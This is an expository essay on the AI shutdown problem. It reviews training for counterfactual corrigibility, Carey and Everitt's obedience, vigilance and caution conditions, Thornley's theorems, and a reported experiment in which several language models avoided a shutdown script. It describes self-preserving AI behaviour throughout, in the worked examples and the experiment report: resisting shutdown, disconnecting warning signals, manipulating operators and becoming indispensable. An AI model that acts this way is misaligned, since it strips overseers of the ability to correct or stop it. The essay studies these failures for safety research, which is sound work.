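In exchange, tailcalled's AI has a belief that is further from the truth and easier to undermine, because the AI gets evidence against it each time its conduct visibly makes someone want to stop it. MIRI's AI can know that its conduct alarms people without contradicting its own false belief, which concerns only a variable that nobody can observe.

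### Choosing the food for a meetup

In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (December 2021), tailcalled accepts Soares's argument as a serious obstacle to using the method for anything more than a stop button. The example is an AI that plans food for a meetup. People might want pizza, chili con carne or a vegetable stir-fry, and the AI should adjust its plans to what they say, for instance by dropping a dish they find ethically objectionable.

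The training would follow the same pattern as before. In each run, the trainer picks a dish at random. The simulated people say, unprompted, that they want it and give random reasons, and the AI scores well if they get that dish. The AI can learn which dish the trainer picked only from what people say, so it listens to them. It has no reason to talk them into anything, because the trainer's choice stays the same whatever they say.

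At a real meetup, people explain their objections to a dish right after the AI suggests it. This could be a coincidence once, but if it keeps happening, the AI has strong evidence that people are reacting to its suggestions. It listened to people only because it took their words as evidence of a preference that it couldn't influence. If its suggestions are producing their words, it no longer has that reason to listen.

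tailcalled had hoped that training would teach the AI never to draw this conclusion about food. But what training teaches may be only a bias against drawing it, which enough evidence can overcome, and training hardly ever tests the AI on that much evidence.

Suppose an objection follows the AI's suggestion by coincidence one time in ten in the training runs. Ten such coincidences in a row then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so there is about a 10% chance that this happens at least once in a billion training runs. To see both effects together, suppose also that the right dish is worth 1,000, that real people object to a bad suggestion nine times out of ten, and that the AI starts out assigning a one-in-a-million probability to the claim that people react to it.

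| Objections in a row | Probability in training | Most that the AI's average training score can lose if it ignores people from then on | AI's belief that people are reacting to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.0009% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 83% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000001 | 99.97% |

Training strongly discourages the AI from ignoring people after one objection, but barely penalizes it for ignoring them after ten, so by then training hardly constrains what it does. It might order whatever is cheapest, or go on listening out of habit. A stronger initial bias would delay the change of belief, but each objection multiplies by nine the odds that people are reacting to the AI. Even if it started with a belief of one in a trillion, the AI would need only 13 objections in a row to think it more likely than not that they were.

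tailcalled draws a general rule from this. When a training score averages over many possible situations, the real situation should have the same statistical properties as those in the average. If it would count as an astronomical coincidence in training, the AI can behave completely differently there without having lost any noticeable score.

### One signal or many

A stop button may avoid the problem because it carries only one bit of information. The AI shuts down at the first attempt, so it never sees ten reactions in a row. It stays near the top of the table, where training has tested it often and ignoring people carries a heavy penalty. In tailcalled's view, the AI would have received only a few bits of evidence that people react to it before shutdown. Tailcalled claims only that a stop button is probably fine under some conditions.

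One of those conditions is that the first attempt succeeds. The AI sees more of people's reactions if the button jams, if people threaten to stop it several times before anyone tries, or if its operators restart it after every shutdown and it remembers the earlier ones. Soares's objection is also broader than the one about repeated coincidences. An AI that has learned about people from books and conversations may know, before anyone has objected to anything, that people react to what it does.

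Guidance that continues while the AI works can't avoid the problem this way, because the AI has to stay on and respond to each correction. The number of possible patterns also grows quickly, with twenty yes-or-no corrections allowing about a million. The training teaches the AI to treat each pattern that follows its own actions as another coincidence.

tailcalled considered scoring the AI by its worst result over all the simulated people instead of by its average. That would give rare runs of coincidences their full importance, but the worst cases are likely to be so extreme that preparing for them would make the AI useless. Making the simulated people more realistic has a different cost. Realistic people respond to the AI at the moment it acts, which gives it some control over when they object. tailcalled refused to allow this, because a design that relies on partial control seemed extremely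 brittle.

In a comment on the post, tailcalled explored a way to use realistic human responses without rewarding the AI for causing them. The trainer first simulates how people respond to the current policy, then alters those responses just enough that people do, or don't, try to stop the AI. Finally, the trainer improves the policy while treating the altered responses as fixed, even though a different policy would have produced different ones.

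Let u(p, π) be the score of a policy p when people respond as they would to π. Training should end at a policy π that is the best reply to the responses it produces, meaning that no p makes u(p, π) higher than u(π, π). But each improvement changes how people respond, which may make the new policy worse than the old one, and training can cycle forever. Taylor's paperclip AI had a similar problem.

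tailcalled suggested having the AI maximise

u(π, π) − (the highest value of u(p, π) for any policy p)

instead. This is never above 0, and it equals 0 exactly when π is the best reply to the responses it produces, so the trainer has a single quantity to improve. However, the maximisation is now over everything π does, including its effect on people's responses, and the AI was supposed to ignore that effect. tailcalled hoped that the subtraction would cancel the incentive to exploit it but wasn't sure that it would.

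## Checking whether humans really control the shutdown

Soares and tailcalled argued over what a trained AI would believe about the people who can stop it. Carey and Everitt avoid that question and judge an AI by what it does, what people know when they decide whether to stop it, and how things turn out for those people.

Their model of a shutdown problem is a causal graph with this chain running through it:

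AI's early action → human request → AI's response → shutdown → human utility.

The early action covers everything the AI has done before the request, such as misleading its operators or building helpers. The human may decide in any way, rational or not. Human utility, G, measures how well things go for the human and needn't resemble the AI's task utility, V. A G of 0 is neutral. The model has only one request because an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, and because one can treat each moment of a longer run as a new shutdown problem.

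### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let W = 1 mean that the human asks the AI to stop. Let "off" be the event that the AI and all its helpers shut down, and let o be everything the human knows when deciding. Carey and Everitt call a policy π shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

1. Obedience: if the human asks the AI to stop, it stops.
   Pr(off | do(W = 1), π) = 1
2. Vigilance: the human asks whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse for them than stopping.
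   If E[G | o, π] < E[G | o, do(off), π], then W = 1.
3. Caution: stopping leaves the human no worse off than neutral, on average.
   E[G | do(off), π] ≥ 0

Because obedience involves an intervention, it covers requests that nobody makes. A weaker version covers only requests people do make, so an AI passes it automatically if it has talked everyone out of asking.

The AI's policy must ensure with probability 1 that the human is vigilant, because the AI's early action affects what the human knows. A human who asks for shutdown too often, or even always, still counts as vigilant. A human who knows more about the AI's plans can stay vigilant with fewer requests. The averages in the condition use the AI's real policy, whatever the human believes about it, so a human who trusts a dishonest AI can fail to be vigilant through no fault of her own.

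Caution is needed because an AI could make itself indispensable. If shutting it down would black out a city, even a vigilant human may have good reason not to ask for a shutdown.

### How the conditions protect people

The proof sorts all possible situations by what the human knows. In some of them, carrying on is worse than stopping. There, a vigilant human asks and an obedient AI stops, so the human gets exactly what stopping is worth. In every other situation carrying on is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over all of them gives

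E[G | π] ≥ E[G | do(off), π] ≥ 0.

Obedience and vigilance give the left-hand inequality, and caution gives the right-hand one.

Suppose letting an AI continue is worth +10 to people in 90% of cases and −100 in the other 10%, and stopping it is worth 0.

| Harmful cases in which the AI stops | Calculation | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Half | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4 |
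| All | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |

The average of 4 could come from an AI that ignores half its orders or from an operator who notices only half the harmful cases. A reviewer can't tell from the average alone which problem to fix.

If stopping is worth −20 to people, the last figure falls to 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The AI now fails the caution condition, but people still do well because they know exactly when to stop it. An operator who can't tell harmful cases from good ones does worse. She expects −1 if the AI continues. When stopping is worth 0, vigilance requires her to ask the AI to stop every time, and she gets 0. When stopping is worth −20, her best choice is never to ask, which leaves her at −1, worse than neutral, even though she is vigilant and the AI is obedient.

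Small lapses in obedience look harmless at first. If the operator recognises every harmful case and the AI obeys 99% of the time, the average is 8.9 instead of 9. But if the harmful outcome were worth −1,000,000, the same lapse would cost 1,000 on average. Carey and Everitt use this idea to prove that nothing weaker than probability 1 is enough. For any policy that sometimes disobeys, or under which people sometimes fail to ask when they should, they construct human values that make the lapse as costly as one likes. (For disobedience, they also suppose that the human asks in circumstances where the AI might refuse.)

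No finite number of tests can establish a probability of exactly 1. An AI that disobeys 1% of requests would obey 300 in a row about 5% of the time.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instruction told them to shut down by running the command again. In the original version, nobody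 had asked the models to stop, so it didn't test obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense.

### Obeying every order while hiding the evidence

Suppose a warning light comes on in the harmful cases, and the operator asks the AI to stop whenever she sees it. As its early action, the AI disconnects the light. It remains perfectly obedient, but the operator never asks it to stop, and the average falls from 9 to −1. She is no longer vigilant, because with the light disconnected, a dark light doesn't mean safety and she ought to ask every time.

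An AI that suppresses only half of the warnings is harder to catch. When the light is off, 5 cases in every 95 are now harmful, and carrying on is worth

(90 × 10 − 5 × 100) / 95 ≈ 4.2.

Carrying on is still better on average than stopping, so the operator has no reason to ask for a shutdown and still counts as vigilant. All three conditions hold, though the AI's concealment has reduced the average from 9 to 4. By the same arithmetic, the AI could suppress up to nine in ten warnings and still meet the conditions. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. Under their definition, it can't withhold so much that carrying on becomes worse on average than stopping, but it can withhold information that would have been very valuable to the people in charge.

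They acknowledge that the conditions permit other kinds of manipulation, and accept this partly because a test of behaviour needs neither access to the AI's internals nor a theory of what it intends. For example, an AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as letting it continue is still good for them overall. It might even manipulate people into being vigilant.

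Giving people more information to solve this problem can also change how willing the AI is to wait for them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI each know things that the other doesn't. Under the best joint policies, giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less. A designer who adds sensors or reports therefore has to work out how these affect the AI's choices as well as the operator's.

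### Good results without human control

An AI that ignored the operator completely but stopped itself in every harmful case would also score 9. Carey and Everitt call such an AI shutdown aligned:

if E[G | o, π] < E[G | o, do(off), π], then Pr(off | o, π) = 1.

Shutdown alignment could be useful where nobody is available to supervise. If the AI is also cautious, people end up no worse off than neutral, as they do with a shutdown instructable AI. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but a shutdown aligned AI may leave people with no control over whether it shuts down.

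The difference shows when people change their minds. Suppose they come to dislike what the AI makes, so that the cases once worth +10 are now worth −10. An obedient AI stops when they ask it to, so the average is 0. The AI that acts on its own judgement of their old preferences carries on in those cases, so the average is −9.

Carey and Everitt turn this into a test called non-obstruction, an idea from Alexander Turner. A policy passes for a given set of changes in people's values and behaviour if, after each change, running the AI is still at least as good as stopping it. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it passes for all changes that don't undermine vigilance. The test doesn't require caution, because it only compares running the AI with stopping it, so an indispensable AI can pass however bad stopping it would be.

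In one chatbot example, an AI manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. The AI is shutdown aligned because it has worked out what the user really wants and stops when it should. But for a user who only wants to be obeyed, the outcome is worth −1, compared with 0 if the AI were switched off.

A shutdown-aligned AI must keep people vigilant and obey their requests if it is cautious, doesn't always shut down, controls its own shutdown and stays uncertain about their values. The uncertainty is essential because an AI that can infer people's preferences from other evidence doesn't need their requests.

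### Verdicts on four algorithms

Carey and Everitt apply the conditions to three existing algorithms and one of their own.

| Algorithm | What it achieves | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The weak version of instructability | People stay vigilant, the AI can still obey after its early action, every request has some chance of occurring, and stopping is safe |
| Causal indifference | Full instructability, with a suitable k | Some policy always obeys, and with large k the best policies keep people vigilant and are cautious |
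| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Shutdown alignment | The AI learns people's values exactly, controls shutdown and knows what they know, and people never ask needlessly |
| Constrained optimisation (new) | Full instructability | Some policy meets all three conditions, and the designer can write them down |

Both indifference methods fail in an example where an operator wants the AI stopped half the time. Without manipulation, the operator asks the AI to shut down exactly when they want it to stop. Manipulation sometimes keeps them from asking, and it also slightly raises the AI's task reward. Under either method, the AI manipulates the operator to get the extra reward and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. It has no incentive to change the instruction, which changes only as a side effect. The operator's average utility is −¼, compared with 0 for shutdown.

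The example against CIRL has an operator who prefers one of three options. If the AI manipulates the operator, their answers may shift by one option or stay accurate. An AI that believes it knows which will happen manipulates the operator and decodes the answer accordingly. If that belief is wrong, the operator's average utility is −⅔. If the AI instead leaves the operator alone and does as told, their average utility is +⅔ either way.

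The new algorithm maximises any reward, but only over policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If such a policy exists, the algorithm finds one by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to G. As Carey and Everitt point out, a designer who could write G down could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less use for a shutdown request. A mistake in G would also weaken the constraints. In the warning-light example, suppose the designer values the harmful outcome at −50 instead of −100. Carrying on blindly then appears to be worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, when it is really worth −1, so the constraints allow the AI to disconnect the light.

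They therefore suggest ways to approximate the conditions without knowing G. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, training could make the AI explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

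### Applying the conditions to the two-branch utility

The two-branch utility is nearly the same as causal indifference, so the manipulated-operator example counts against it too. The three conditions show more precisely where the weakness is.

It does best on obedience, because a higher k makes the AI try harder to make attempts to stop it succeed. In the earlier worked example, guarding the button raised the success rate to 99%. That fails the formal test, though here it leaves people only 0.1 worse off on average. B must also cover helpers, or the delegation gap lets an AI get a perfect stop score while its work continues elsewhere.

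The design does much worse on vigilance. Suppose leaving the warning light connected lowers V by one unit. In the continue branch nobody tries to stop the AI whatever the light does, and in the stop branch somebody tries anyway. The light affects the two scores only by lowering V, so the AI disconnects it. For people who relied on the light, the outcome drops from 9 to −1. The design succeeds in giving the AI no reason to influence their decision, but the AI has removed the evidence they needed to make it. Unless V itself rewards keeping people informed, they need a source of evidence that the AI can't alter.

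The formula also doesn't ensure caution. The stop score is 1 once the AI has shut down, whatever happens next. If V is highest when a hospital's power supply depends on the AI, B does not discourage that arrangement. A designer could replace B with a stop utility that also scores the aftermath, but would then have to specify what a safe stop is. With k at 1,000, if a harmful stop scored 0.8 instead of 1, the AI would give up as much as 200 units of V to make the stop safe.

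### Thornley's three theorems

Carey and Everitt's tests apply to a proposed policy. Thornley's theorems instead identify conditions under which an AI will interfere with its shutdown button, so any design that works must violate at least one of those conditions. In the table, a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories according to the AI's own beliefs.

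| Condition | Meaning | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The AI's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its own next choice and plans accordingly | 1 |
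| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind, in itself, whether it tried to interfere with the button | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between parts of a lottery that it likes equally makes no difference | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X instead of Y | 1 |
| Pareto Indifference | Trajectories with the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown are equally good | 3 |
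| Patience | It will give up some utility now for enough utility later, and will turn down extra utility now if that would cost it enough later | 3 |

In the First Theorem, the AI can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely, and its choice affects nothing else. The AI reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

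The Second Theorem shows why such preferences are hard to avoid. If the AI has no preference between two options, anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other. Suppose an AI discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The AI can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

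The Third Theorem shows that when the patience condition holds, an AI will give up utility early on to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button. The more patient the AI is, the more utility it will give up. For example, suppose an AI would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether it has an idle step before shutdown. It will then forgo the 50 facts to avoid being shut down at the second step.

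### Which condition the two-branch utility gives up

The two-branch utility gives every policy a single number, so it ranks policies completely and transitively. It does not penalize interference as such. If "chances" means real chances, it does not satisfy Better Chances. When k is 50,000, a shutdown on request adds far more to the score than a finished task worth 1,000, but the AI does nothing to make people more likely to request one.

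We can also describe the AI by the odds it acts on, which give the two branches equal weight whatever it does. The AI then satisfies all the conditions of the First Theorem, but its situation doesn't fit the theorem, which requires that interfering change only the chance of a press and not the value of what follows. In the worked example with 1% accidents and 5% failed attempts, if the AI has left the button alone, an unpressed button nearly always means that nobody tried to stop it, so an unpressed button is worth about 952 to the AI on average. If the AI has disabled the button, an unpressed button is equally likely to mean that somebody tried and failed or that nobody tried, so it is worth only 500 on average.

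This protection lasts as long as the AI considers both branches possible. Once it is certain that nobody will try to stop it, the theorem applies again, and the AI will weld the button in place if it loses nothing by doing so.

Thorstad questions how much the First Theorem proves about dangerous situations, because it describes what an AI prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to stop gives an AI evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an AI with some respect for people's wishes will care whether it has resisted them, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The two-branch utility also makes an AI's preferences depend on whether it has been asked to stop, but doesn't require any wider respect for what people want.

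Thornley doubts that training could make an AI reliably averse to interfering with the shutdown button. An AI trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only the methods that training covered, and could still set up a decoy button or use misleading arguments. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the AI when it has an unusually good opportunity to interfere. Thorstad replies that an AI that sometimes disregards people's wishes is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after emphatic warnings. He may be right that a catastrophic AI is unlikely, but a shutdown button is a precaution against that possibility.

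### Thornley's alternative: incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes giving up Completeness instead. His AI has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning those in which shutdown comes at the same time. Between trajectories of different lengths it has a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because slightly improving one trajectory doesn't make the AI prefer it. Many people have such a gap between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and a slightly higher salary for either wouldn't make them prefer it. Under a further principle, Timestep Dominance, the AI prefers an option that is at least as good for every possible time of shutdown and better for some. Suppose that leaving the shutdown button alone yields 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, while blocking the button yields 0 and 2 but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10%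 to 90%. An AI that maximises expected value blocks the button, for an average of 1.8 rather than 1.2. Thornley's AI leaves it alone, because that is better by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late.

Thornley and others have trained agents along these lines in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins efficiently and chose almost at random between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that such an agent takes the shorter run about half the time even when the longer one offers a thousand times as many coins. Losing those coins is tolerable if shutdown alone determines how long a run lasts, but not if the agent also has to choose between quick and lengthy tasks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also connects incomplete preferences with the shutdown problem, which it models as a game in which an AI assists a human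 and can defer to the human, block its own shutdown, or cause it.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer could put these questions to any proposed design:

1. Whose request counts, and can the AI change who those people are?
2. Would the AI stop if one of them asked at an unexpected moment, or does the evidence cover only requests that people have already made?
3. Does a stop include every copy, helper and successor?
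4. What will people know when they decide, and which of their sources of information can the AI not alter?
5. Given what the AI really does, would people ask in every case where stopping is better for them?
6. How well off are people after a shutdown, and can the AI make stopping more costly for them?
7. If people changed their minds about what they want, would the AI still stop?
8. Which of Thornley's conditions does the design break, and does it still break it once the AI is sure that nobody will press the button?
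9. Do any of these answers depend on knowing people's true utility, on the AI's own model being right, or on behaviour that nobody has seen outside training?
10. Does the AI do useful work when nobody asks it to stop?
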